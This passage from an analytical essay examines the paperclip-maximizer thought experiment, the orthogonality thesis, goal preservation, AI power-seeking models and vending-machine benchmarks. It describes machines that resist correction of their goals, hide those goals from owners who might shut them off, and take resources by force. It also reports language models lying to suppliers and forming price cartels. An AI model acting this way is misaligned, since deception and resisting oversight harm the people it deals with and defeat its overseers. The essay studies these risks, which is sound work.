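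A longer draft of Yudkowsky's article, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, acknowledges this difficulty. It answers that a paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism in order to make more paperclips later, without needing any curiosity. That seems right for research with a foreseeable use. It is less obvious for discoveries like those people have made while playing with ideas that seemed useless, though a machine that knew this history could set aside time for play because it expected this to lead to more paperclips.

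### A million dollars per paperclip

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a great many. We would build mines, train engineers and remember to eat, and we could think clearly about paperclips even though they were pointless. If people can plan this well for paperclips when someone pays them, Yudkowsky argues, there could also be an agent that plans equally well because it wants paperclips.

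He distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In its *weak form*, the thesis is only that such an agent exists among all possible designs. In its *strong form*, the claim is that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Nobody could work out how to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, whatever the aliens paid, but working out how to make paperclips is easy. The strong form would be false if a machine could want paperclips for their own sake only by having a mental defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they were. A machine that made them for pay would not need the defect, so it could become more intelligent.

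The thought experiment makes the weak form very plausible. It also shows that skilled planning about paperclips doesn't require a sensible reason for wanting them, since the aliens' reason could be as silly as one likes. But everyone in the story has a further goal, which is money, and would stop if the payments stopped. The story therefore does not show what the strong form requires, that a mind could have paperclips as its final goal and remain just as capable.

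Armstrong tries to fill this gap by building the incentive into the machine. He observes that people will pursue almost any goal in great detail if someone holds a gun to their head, and that the gun does not make them less intelligent. Employees organise, design and write things they don't care about in exchange for a salary. So an engineer could build a single program from two parts, a capable planner whose main goal is to survive and a simple monitor that counts paperclips and threatens to erase the planner if the count is too low. From the outside, the program would behave like a single intelligent agent devoted to paperclips. It is debatable whether paperclips are really its final goal, since the planner has a strong reason to disable the monitor. Armstrong expects that a planner at all like a human would soon adopt the monitor's goal, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

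### What an opponent would have to deny

Armstrong also argues from theory to practice. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that collects as much reward as possible from whatever environment it is in. AIXI works with any reward signal, so in theory a superb planner could have any goal that we can measure and turn into a reward. But AIXI would need infinite computing power, so Armstrong imagines giving such a super-agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the super-agent's goal as well as possible. If the super-agent could succeed, that machine is physically possible.

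Much of the argument depends on that "if", but it is hard to deny. An opponent would have to name a goal that no machine could pursue efficiently, and hold that any attempt to build such a machine must fail, even if a whole society had a million years, enormous resources and a powerful incentive. The opponent would also have to say that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

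AIXI is an awkward starting point for a paperclip maximizer because it maximizes its reward signal, not the number of objects the signal is supposed to measure. A clever enough AIXI might seize control of the signal instead of making paperclips. Yudkowsky says that even a limited, computable version of AIXI could not easily be redesigned to pursue making diamonds. He does not think this hurts the thesis, which requires only that some suitable design exist for each goal.

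Armstrong makes a different argument for AIs that people could actually build. If people can build a human-level AI, he thinks they could give it roughly any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. With finer control, they might take the mind of a devoted charity worker and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is speculative.

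For machines smarter than people, he relies on an *oracle*, a superintelligence that only gives accurate answers to questions about the world. A human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips could use the oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then pick the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Someone who believes that every superintelligence becomes moral could reply that the oracle would refuse to help, but they must then also hold that nobody can build a superhuman predictor without giving it motives of its own.

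Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines we could build. He finds it very implausible that all superintelligences would converge on a small set of goals, partly because any designer with an unusual goal would work hard to prevent that convergence. It is harder to rule out that there are large categories of goals we could not build into a machine.

### Why the machine would keep its goal

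Wilks objected that a machine with an odd goal might discard it after thinking it over. Bostrom answered with goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to preserve its current goals. This tendency is why a girl who cares only about stickers would refuse a pill that made her care about clean dishes instead.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds. Their agents can rewrite themselves at any moment, including their utility functions. Let *h* stand for everything that has happened up to step *k*, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. An agent might then maximize either of these sums:

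$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k-1}u_{1}(h_k)\Big]$$

The agent on the left scores each stage of the future by the utility function it will have by then, while the agent on the right scores the whole future by the one it has now. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. The agent on the left makes the change at once, because it would then give every future the maximum score. The agent on the right declines if it foresees that it would then play worse chess. If it does not foresee the effects of changing itself, it has no preference either way and may ruin its own goal by accident.

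A machine keeps its goal if it judges the future by its present goal and can predict what altering itself would do. A planner able to take over the world could presumably make that prediction. Whether it judges by its present goal depends on how its makers designed it. Everitt and colleagues add that a machine that does so would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in its goal. Their proof also does not rule out a chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports wins that never happened.

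Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the smileys, proved an earlier, more limited result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent does not modify its utility function, assuming it changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires has some bias towards choices that preserve them, though this does not guarantee that it will preserve them.

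In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that the argument rests on a mistake about time. An agent that abandons its goal, they say, does not thereby fail to do something necessary for a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she does not press it, she paints on the first day, when she wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer does. She never neglects a goal that she has at the time.

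In an online debate about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic argued that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and is choosing something that will prevent it. Another commenter thought that an agent willing to drop its goal could not be using that goal to evaluate the future. Southan replied that the agent could use the goal this way and still regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer had the goal.

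An agent could be like that, and Southan is right that rationality alone does not forbid it. The paperclip machine in the formula is different, because it counts every paperclip that results from a plan, whatever the machine will want by the time they are made. Dropping the goal would result in fewer paperclips, so the machine ranks that plan low. It therefore preserves its goal because of how it compares plans, and a machine built differently might not.

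Bostrom lists situations in which even an agent with a settled goal might change it. If others can inspect its goals, it may gain by actually adopting the goal of keeping its promises, since partners would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Others may reward or punish it for the goals it has. It may have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate. Or some rarely relevant part of its goal may take up more storage than it is worth. People change their goals for mixed reasons. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, without yet caring much for children.

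Critics can point to a case in which a machine whose only final goal is paperclips might do best to start caring about people. If its owner could read that goal directly and would switch the machine off because of it, pretending to care would not help. But the machine would start caring only because it expected more paperclips that way, and it would prefer to hide its goal if it could.

### The genie knows, but doesn't care

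In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, used these ideas to answer an earlier version of Loosemore's argument that a machine so wrong about happiness could never have become powerful. Bensinger imagines summoning a superintelligence, wishing for his values to be fulfilled, and ending up in a heap of ashes. He has overlooked the possibility that the machine might understand exactly what he meant and have no interest in doing it. It cannot have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish, because then it would not be a superintelligence, and nobody built it to hate him.

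One natural response is to tell the machine to do what we mean. Davis's rule about admirable dead people is a version of this, and Bensinger agrees that something like it could work in principle. But he objects that programmers have to give the machine a goal while it is still a *seed*, an early program that will later improve itself. The programmers do not understand human values well enough to write them down, and the seed does not yet understand them well enough to help. The later superintelligence could tell the programmers exactly what they should have written, but by then it has the goal they did write, and goal-content integrity gives it a reason to keep that goal.

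The programmers could try telling the seed that, once it is clever enough, it should work out what they really wanted and adopt that as its goal. Bensinger replies that they would have to express this instruction in code too. The seed needs some test for recognising "what they really wanted", and the programmers have to write that test with their present understanding. If the test is slightly wrong, the machine will become very good at passing the wrong test. To get it right, the programmers would have to solve the problem themselves, before the superintelligence existed to help them.

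Bensinger's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects understanding to fix a bad goal. It applies less well when a machine is given its goal after it already understands a great deal. Bensinger was thinking of programmers who write a goal by hand for a machine that knows very little, whereas developers of language models teach a model how to behave after it has learned an enormous amount about people from their writing. His argument still applies to any motives a system has before that training, but it cannot show that such training must come too late.

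Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered the wrong argument. Loosemore had argued that the machine would be incoherent, not that a machine too dumb to understand friendliness was too dumb to be dangerous. The charge of incoherence may apply to a machine that is trying to make people happy, but it does not apply to one whose goal is to make paperclips.

### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

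Critics sometimes suspect that the orthogonality thesis is true only because of how its defenders define intelligence. If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, it is hardly surprising that intelligence is compatible with any goal. Yudkowsky replies that the word does not matter, because the danger depends on what the machine can do. A machine that can enclose a star in solar collectors is just as dangerous if philosophers decline to call it intelligent.

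He is right that a broader definition would not make anyone safer, but the narrow one does not prove the thesis. Under the narrow definition, it could still be impossible for a system to become extremely good at prediction and planning without also acquiring some concern for people, just as no animal can become extremely good at flying and also weigh ten tonnes. Settling the question takes an argument like Armstrong's, or an experiment.

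Some arguments for the thesis would also prove too much. Yudkowsky points out that if a million bits can specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such minds, so a claim that at least one mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Arbital acknowledges that the same argument would suggest that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may well exist, but the belief would presumably interfere with their engineering.

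False arithmetic makes a machine's predictions worse, and its bridges fall down. But a machine that prefers paperclips to people can have exactly the same beliefs about bridges as a machine with the opposite preference, and build equally good ones. Anyone who treats a pointless goal as a kind of error therefore has to say what the machine would get wrong because of it. If nothing it predicts or builds would turn out worse, intelligence in the narrow sense would not correct the error.

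### From possible to likely

The arguments above support the claim that a capable machine could have almost any goal. They do not show that its goal would be a random draw from all possible goals, almost none of which would be good for us. Similarly, a keyboard can produce any string of letters, but most of what people type on one is words. The thesis's name can suggest a random draw because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

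Bostrom writes in a footnote that the thesis implies most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong notes that the first advanced AIs will come from specific teams aiming at a small range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good ones. Researchers also disagree about how confident to be in the theoretical claim. On Arbital, Yudkowsky put his confidence in the thesis at 99%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that confidence far too high, even for a version that let the machine be half as efficient as its rivals, though he would have called that version very likely.

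One sceptic who commented there complained that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they put it to work. This is a fair criticism of those who infer from the thesis that disaster is probable, but less fair to those who use it against Pinker's claim that the scenario refutes itself, since they only need to show possibility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws another modest conclusion from the thesis. Since intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, people about to deploy a very capable system should not be extremely confident that it will be an exception.

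Anyone who thinks a paperclip machine is likely needs further reasons. Bostrom offers one, which is that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, because the digits are much simpler to specify. Bensinger adds that the world constantly corrects a machine's false predictions, but it is hard to arrange equally reliable correction for bad answers to ethical questions. Both considerations suggest that a mistake is easier to make than Pinker supposes. But hardly anyone wants a machine that only calculates pi, and people usually try to build what they want. Bostrom suggests predicting a machine's goals from what its designers want and how competent they are or, if it copies a human brain, from that brain.

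## Whether the machine must sell its paperclips

A machine with a small budget does have to sell its paperclips, because a factory that cannot sell them soon runs out of money. Taken literally, the objection is that a machine clever enough to expand a paperclip business would know this, and would stop making paperclips when nobody wanted more. But the need to sell doesn't imply that the machine would stop when demand ran out.

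### Two factories with $1,000 each

Suppose two factories start with $1,000 each. A paperclip costs 1 cent to make and sells for 2 cents, and buyers will take 5 million in all. One factory belongs to a machine whose final goal is to have as much money as possible, and the other to a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both machines know how many paperclips people will buy and what they use them for.

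Each machine spends its $1,000 on 100,000 paperclips, sells them for $2,000, and spends that on 200,000 more. For five rounds they do exactly the same thing.

| Round | Money at the start | Paperclips made | Total made so far | Money after selling them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | $8,000 |
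| 4 | $8,000 | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | 1,600,000 | 3,100,000 | $32,000 |

After round five, buyers want only 1.9 million more paperclips. The profit-seeking machine makes those for $19,000, sells them for $38,000, and stops with 5 million paperclips made and $51,000 in the bank. The paperclip-counting machine sells the 1.9 million too, because it can use the money. Then it spends all $51,000 making another 5.1 million paperclips that nobody will buy, and ends with 10.1 million made and no money.

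The counting machine was right to sell its paperclips. Without sales, its $1,000 would have paid for only 100,000 paperclips, about a hundredth of what it made. It would have sold them even if it counted only the paperclips it still owned, since each sale paid for two more. But selling was a sub-goal, so once there were no more buyers, the machine dropped it and spent its savings on making more paperclips. Selling is much closer to the profit-seeking machine's goal, so that machine stops making paperclips when nobody wants another.

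In a real factory, the owner would see the bank balance falling and switch the machine off after losing at most $51,000. A machine that depends on customers can do only as much damage as its budget allows. The catastrophe in Bostrom's story therefore requires a machine that can get resources without customers.

### Profit is a stand-in too

Saying that the machine must sell its paperclips replaces one imperfect measure of what the owner wants with a better but still imperfect one, profit. The profit-seeking machine has stopped making paperclips, but it still pursues more money, and with $51,000 to invest it will look for another business or for ways to charge more in this one. The owner wanted money to live on, without going to prison or poisoning the town. Profit usually goes along with those wishes, because cheated customers leave and courts punish fraud. A machine that can avoid such consequences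 can profit in ways the owner would not want, as happens in Hibbard's story about the company Omniscience.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that companies already behave like the machines in these stories. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for more strawberries. Chiang remarks that every tech startup wishes it could do the same, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He uses the word "insight" for people's ability to recognize that they have been carried away by a goal, often because a friend or a therapist points it out. He thinks technology executives have created "a devil in their own image", imagining a machine without insight because their own companies have none.

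Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble hypothetical superintelligences, but thought the resemblance made the machines more believable. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, he wrote, because it consists entirely of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander also pointed out that the worry about AI came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley executives took it up, so the executives' psychology could hardly explain it.

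Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism. Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, and a fair reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence has to be ruthless.

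Alexander's example shows that an organisation can contain knowledge that has little effect on what it does, but it is weaker evidence about a single mind. At Facebook, the people who know what users value may not be the ones who set the targets, whereas in the paperclip machine one system has the knowledge and makes the decisions. The comparison may also make companies look worse than they are. Employees have consciences, families and a fear of prosecution, and they sometimes refuse to do what would be most profitable, while a machine that ran the whole company by itself would have no employees to refuse.

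### Language models in charge of a shop

Researchers have begun to let AI systems run small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests how well a language model manages a simulated vending machine, where it orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most of their runs. But every model failed in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot its orders or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. Petersson also saw the test as relevant to safety, because a dangerous AI would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios people worry about. The paperclip machine needs to acquire capital during its first five rounds.

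Models have become much better at this. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The instructions say the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the mid-November standings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an average of $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with $15,515.

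Some models made money in ways that few real shop owners would approve of. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had reasoned its way to a made-up one, which rules out slips of memory.

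The company also runs an "arena" where several models operate competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. It broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid customers $8.54 in total refunds. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In reasoning quoted in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship".

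This was not disobedience, because the imaginary owner had said that only the bank balance counted. A real owner who gave the same instruction would presumably still not want his machine to break competition law. Opus 5 knew about the law and at times acted as though it didn't matter, much as Alexander would predict. But the instruction did not force models to behave badly. Under the same scoring rule, Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it earned more than any of the three models that did. These models seem to bring their own motives to the job, and those motives differ from one version to the next.

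The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected that the people they dealt with weren't real. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper that describes the test. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and wondered whether its trading partners were fake. Petersson said in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that this leaves it unclear whether such a test shows how a model would treat a real customer.

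Trials with real customers have mostly gone wrong in the opposite way, with agents that put too little weight on profit and gave in too easily to whoever was talking to them. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase was unprofitable because of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. Results improved in a second phase, but the organisers had changed the model, its instructions, its tools and the division of work together, so nobody can tell which change helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, none of which made a meaningful profit. The agents running them tended to put pleasing customers before making money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls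 that Wall Street Journal reporters talked another machine into giving away its entire stock.

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, shows how profit can fail as a measure even when nobody cheats. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, but it advertised heavily and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally, yet it came first with an average loss of $89. Andon Labs said the model had won by working out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. That may well be true over a few days, but it is not what people want from a business.

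### When taking is cheaper than buying

All these machines needed customers because they had no other way to get resources. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Gans modelled a machine that has another way to get them. The model uses the "jungle" economy of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the stronger party takes what the weaker one owns.

Gans lines people up by strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and writes *f(s)* for what the person at strength *s* owns. The machine starts with no strength and can buy some. Reaching strength *y* costs it *c(y)*, and lets it take everything that people weaker than *y* own. It therefore chooses *y* to make the resources left for paperclips as large as possible:

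$$\max_{y}\;\left[\int_{0}^{y} f(s)\,ds - c(y)\right]$$

If the next person owns $10, the machine robs them when becoming strong enough to do so costs $6, but not when it costs $12. Gans shows that if every such step brings in more than it costs, the machine ends up stronger than everyone and takes everything. It must also find ways to make paperclips from things other than metal, since otherwise most of what it could take would be useless to it.

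The model changes the story of the two factories. A far-sighted counting machine would not spend its last $51,000 on paperclips if that money could buy the means to take a steelworks. It would look like a good business for longer, and customers would matter to it only as a source of money for the next step. Frank Lantz's computer game *Universal Paperclips* follows this course. The player sells paperclips, then earns money faster on the stock market, and eventually releases "HypnoDrones" that bring the world under the AI's control. Rhizome's review *Bostrom's Basilisk* notes that players must retrain themselves early on to value paperclips over wealth.

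The model probably makes conquest easier than it would be in reality, because it assumes that using power takes no resources once the machine has it, and that weaker people cannot join forces against the machine. If the owners of the steelworks could call on the police and the army, seizing the steelworks might take far more resources than it is worth, and the machine would do better to buy steel.

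### Would the machine be afraid of its own helpers?

Gans accepts that a paperclip machine would want power, but argues that it might choose not to acquire it. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would be stronger than the machine that created it, and would take the machine's resources to become stronger still, leaving nothing for paperclips. The machine would face the same problem that people face when they switch on a superintelligence, and it would be clever enough to foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It could safely use research specialists, because they would lack the power to take its resources.

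If Gans is right, the machine must sell its paperclips, because it can get resources only through voluntary trade. He concludes that the machine's existence cannot make people worse off. That seems too strong even if his assumptions hold. Voluntary trade can harm third parties, for instance through pollution, and a buyer or supplier can accept a bad deal because someone lied about prices, as several of the models running vending machines did.

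Gans's argument depends mostly on the assumption about specialists. He considers whether the machine could design a specialist that handed over whatever it acquired, but answers that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep gathering power just in case. He leaves open whether a single AI could learn to gain power by itself while keeping its original goal, and says the danger returns if it could.

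The machine could also avoid the problem more simply, by giving its own goal to the helper. Gans's control problem arises only when the two have different goals. People find it hard to write down everything they care about, so they can't easily build a helper that shares their goals. But a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips has a goal that fits in one sentence, and it might be able to copy itself exactly. It would then lose nothing if the copy became more powerful, so long as the copy kept the goal and the goal did not depend on which of them made the paperclips. It might still hesitate if it wasn't sure that a much-improved copy would keep the same goal. Gans's argument is therefore better at explaining why a machine might be cautious than at showing that people would be safe. In his summary for the economics site VoxEU, Gans says the greater risk may be an old-fashioned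 one, that somebody builds an AI whose goal is power and it succeeds.

### Why trade might not protect people

One might hope that a superintelligence would keep trading with us, because David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 of both. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

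Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects anyone. The arithmetic assumes that both countries go on existing and compares only trading with not trading, leaving out the option of Freedonia taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many went to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the hay they ate. Similarly, what people could produce with their land and sunlight might be worth less to a superintelligence than what it could produce with the same resources.

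As a rough illustration, a customer who buys 200 paperclips a year pays $4, which is enough to make 400 more. The customer's car contains roughly 900 kilograms of steel, enough for about 900,000 paperclips of a gram each. Ignoring the cost of taking the car and bending the wire, the customer would need 2,250 years to pay for that many. A machine that could take cars easily would not keep people around as customers, but one that had to fight for every car might prefer the $4 a year. While it was still weak, it would have to rely on sales.

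Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how much stronger the machine is, and he has in mind one that could surround the Sun with solar collectors. Some people hope such a machine would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so sparing it would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky replies that however rich Arnault is, he will only give $77 to a stranger if he wants to, and he won't buy a stranger's cookie for $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running, which is only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A machine that cared about people could easily spare that much power, but one that cared only about paperclips would use it to make more of them.

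## The case that a vague goal has to be completed from its purpose

A machine that maximizes the number of paperclips has to know what to count. The formula for its choices assumes that every object either is a paperclip or isn't. But the philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that "maximize paperclips" is too vague to be a complete goal, and that a machine filling in the details would have to consider why people wanted paperclips. If he is right, the intended purpose helps determine what the goal is, so the machine cannot treat that purpose as just another fact about people. He presents the argument as devil's advocacy and builds it mostly from premises he thinks Bostrom already accepts.

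### Staples, clamps and clips too small to see

Petersen asks whether staples or C-clamps count as paperclips. He also asks about clips only 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy they would snap on first use, and clips that exist only in a computer simulation. Programmers could settle some of these cases in advance, but many more would remain. They could show the machine a sample and tell it to make things like that, but the machine would still have to determine whether "like that" refers to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

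The answers matter a great deal for a maximizer. An ordinary paperclip is about 3 centimetres long and weighs about a gram. A 20-nanometre clip is 1.5 million times shorter, so a gram of steel would make more than three billion billion of them. If clips that small count, the machine has no reason to make any other kind.

Petersen asks whether an object just like an ordinary paperclip still counts as one if nobody can ever use it, because all the paper and all the people have been made into clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine cannot raise its count by destroying everyone who might use one. It would have to leave some paper and some people to clip it, which Petersen thinks would make it considerably less threatening.

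The outcome could still be very unpleasant. The machine might keep people in sheds and have them clip blank sheets together all day, which would be another perverse instantiation, like the facial paralysis that satisfies "Make us smile". Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why adding one more condition rarely solves the problem. When a goal includes only some of the things people care about, the best way to achieve it usually pushes the others to extremes. If the goal specifies only the number of clips, their size is unconstrained, so the machine shrinks them. If the programmers then require usable clips, the machine looks for the easiest way to make clips usable, and the users' comfort is still unconstrained.

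Bostrom and Soares think of such a goal as definite but wrong, while Petersen treats the same examples as signs that the goal is unfinished. A machine can simply pursue a definite goal, but it has to finish an unfinished one, and it might use the goal's purpose to do so. But a working program may leave less unfinished than Petersen supposes. If part of the machine scores objects by how much they resemble paperclips, it will give a staple some score even if no one thought about staples. Only a machine that treats the score as a guess about something else has a reason to investigate further.

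### Learning what one finally wants

Petersen (2020) argues in *Machines learning values* that a machine must learn its goal because nobody can write out the whole goal in advance. Machines routinely learn sub-goals. Petersen gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen more than its knights because keeping the queen usually helped it win, but it would give up the queen when that won the game.

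Learning a final goal, by comparison, seems impossible. AlphaZero could learn what its queen was worth because it could measure its mistakes against a standard, winning. If the paperclip machine corrected its final goal against some standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changed the goal without one, the change was arbitrary, and it learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" because it supports Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate.

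Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading cheer, and most readers think he has learned something. One could say that he changed his final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it. Petersen sees no sharp line between these descriptions, because happiness is too vague a goal to guide anyone who has not decided what it consists of.

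He draws here on *specificationism*, the view that we sometimes reason about what to do by making a vague end more definite. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai defended the idea in the 1960s. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, distinguishes a means to an end from a part of that end. A train ticket is a means to a good holiday, but swimming in the sea may be part of one, and someone who chooses the sea over the museums is deciding what sort of holiday to want. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specifying an end as a kind of reasoning separate from applying a rule or finding a means.

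Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, an automated transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without stopping or changing. A commuter stuck in traffic might well want it built at once, but no supplier could have bid on a part, because this description did not yet specify what to build.

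Petersen proposes a standard of *coherence* for filling in such a description without a further goal. The machine would look for the combination of beliefs and aims that fits together best, and it could revise any of them. If its description of a paperclip both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres, it would have to revise the description. If it discovered that some material did not exist, it would stop trying to make clips from that material. In his later paper, he compares the process to planning wedding seating, where the host tries different arrangements to find the one in which the guests get on best overall.

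This is a believable account of how people settle vague aims, but coherence allows too many answers. A machine could consistently count only clips that hold paper, or anything of the right shape. The designers of Aramis already cared about passengers and costs, which helped them choose. A machine that wants only to maximize something called paperclips has much less to go on. Petersen acknowledged in 2020 that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, and that an agent must start with some demands.

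The machine might also prefer whichever answer is easiest to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", which means changing what you want to match what you can get, the reverse of wishful thinking. People do it when they decide they never wanted the grapes they cannot reach. A machine choosing between definitions of "paperclip" could make its apparent success three billion billion times greater by counting the tiny ones.

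### From descendants back to designers

Petersen extends coherence through time to bring the makers' purpose into the goal. He begins with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Bostrom should count Hortense as a bad planner, because she is plotting against herself and so violates goal-content integrity. A coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate.

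For software, it may be unclear who those future selves are, because programs can copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds. Bostrom suggested that for some purposes one might tell such agents apart by "teleological threads", meaning lines of succession that share a goal, rather than by the machines they run on. A paperclip machine would then treat a descendant that shared its goal much as it treated its own future self.

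Petersen then adds a step he describes as his own. Just as the machine aims its successors at its goals, it must see that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. It can guess why the designers would want more paperclips and why they wouldn't, and while it is still working out its goal, it must keep that goal recognisably continuous with theirs. This would lead it to maximize *useful* paperclips.

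Goal-content integrity doesn't support this step. The machine cares what its successors want because their goals affect how many paperclips will exist, but it has no similar reason to care what its designers wanted. If it already counted tiny clips, it would build successors that did too, even if this would have dismayed its designers. The lack of a sharp line between a future self and a descendant doesn't support the step either, because a machine can be unsure where it ends and still easily tell its own goal from its owner's.

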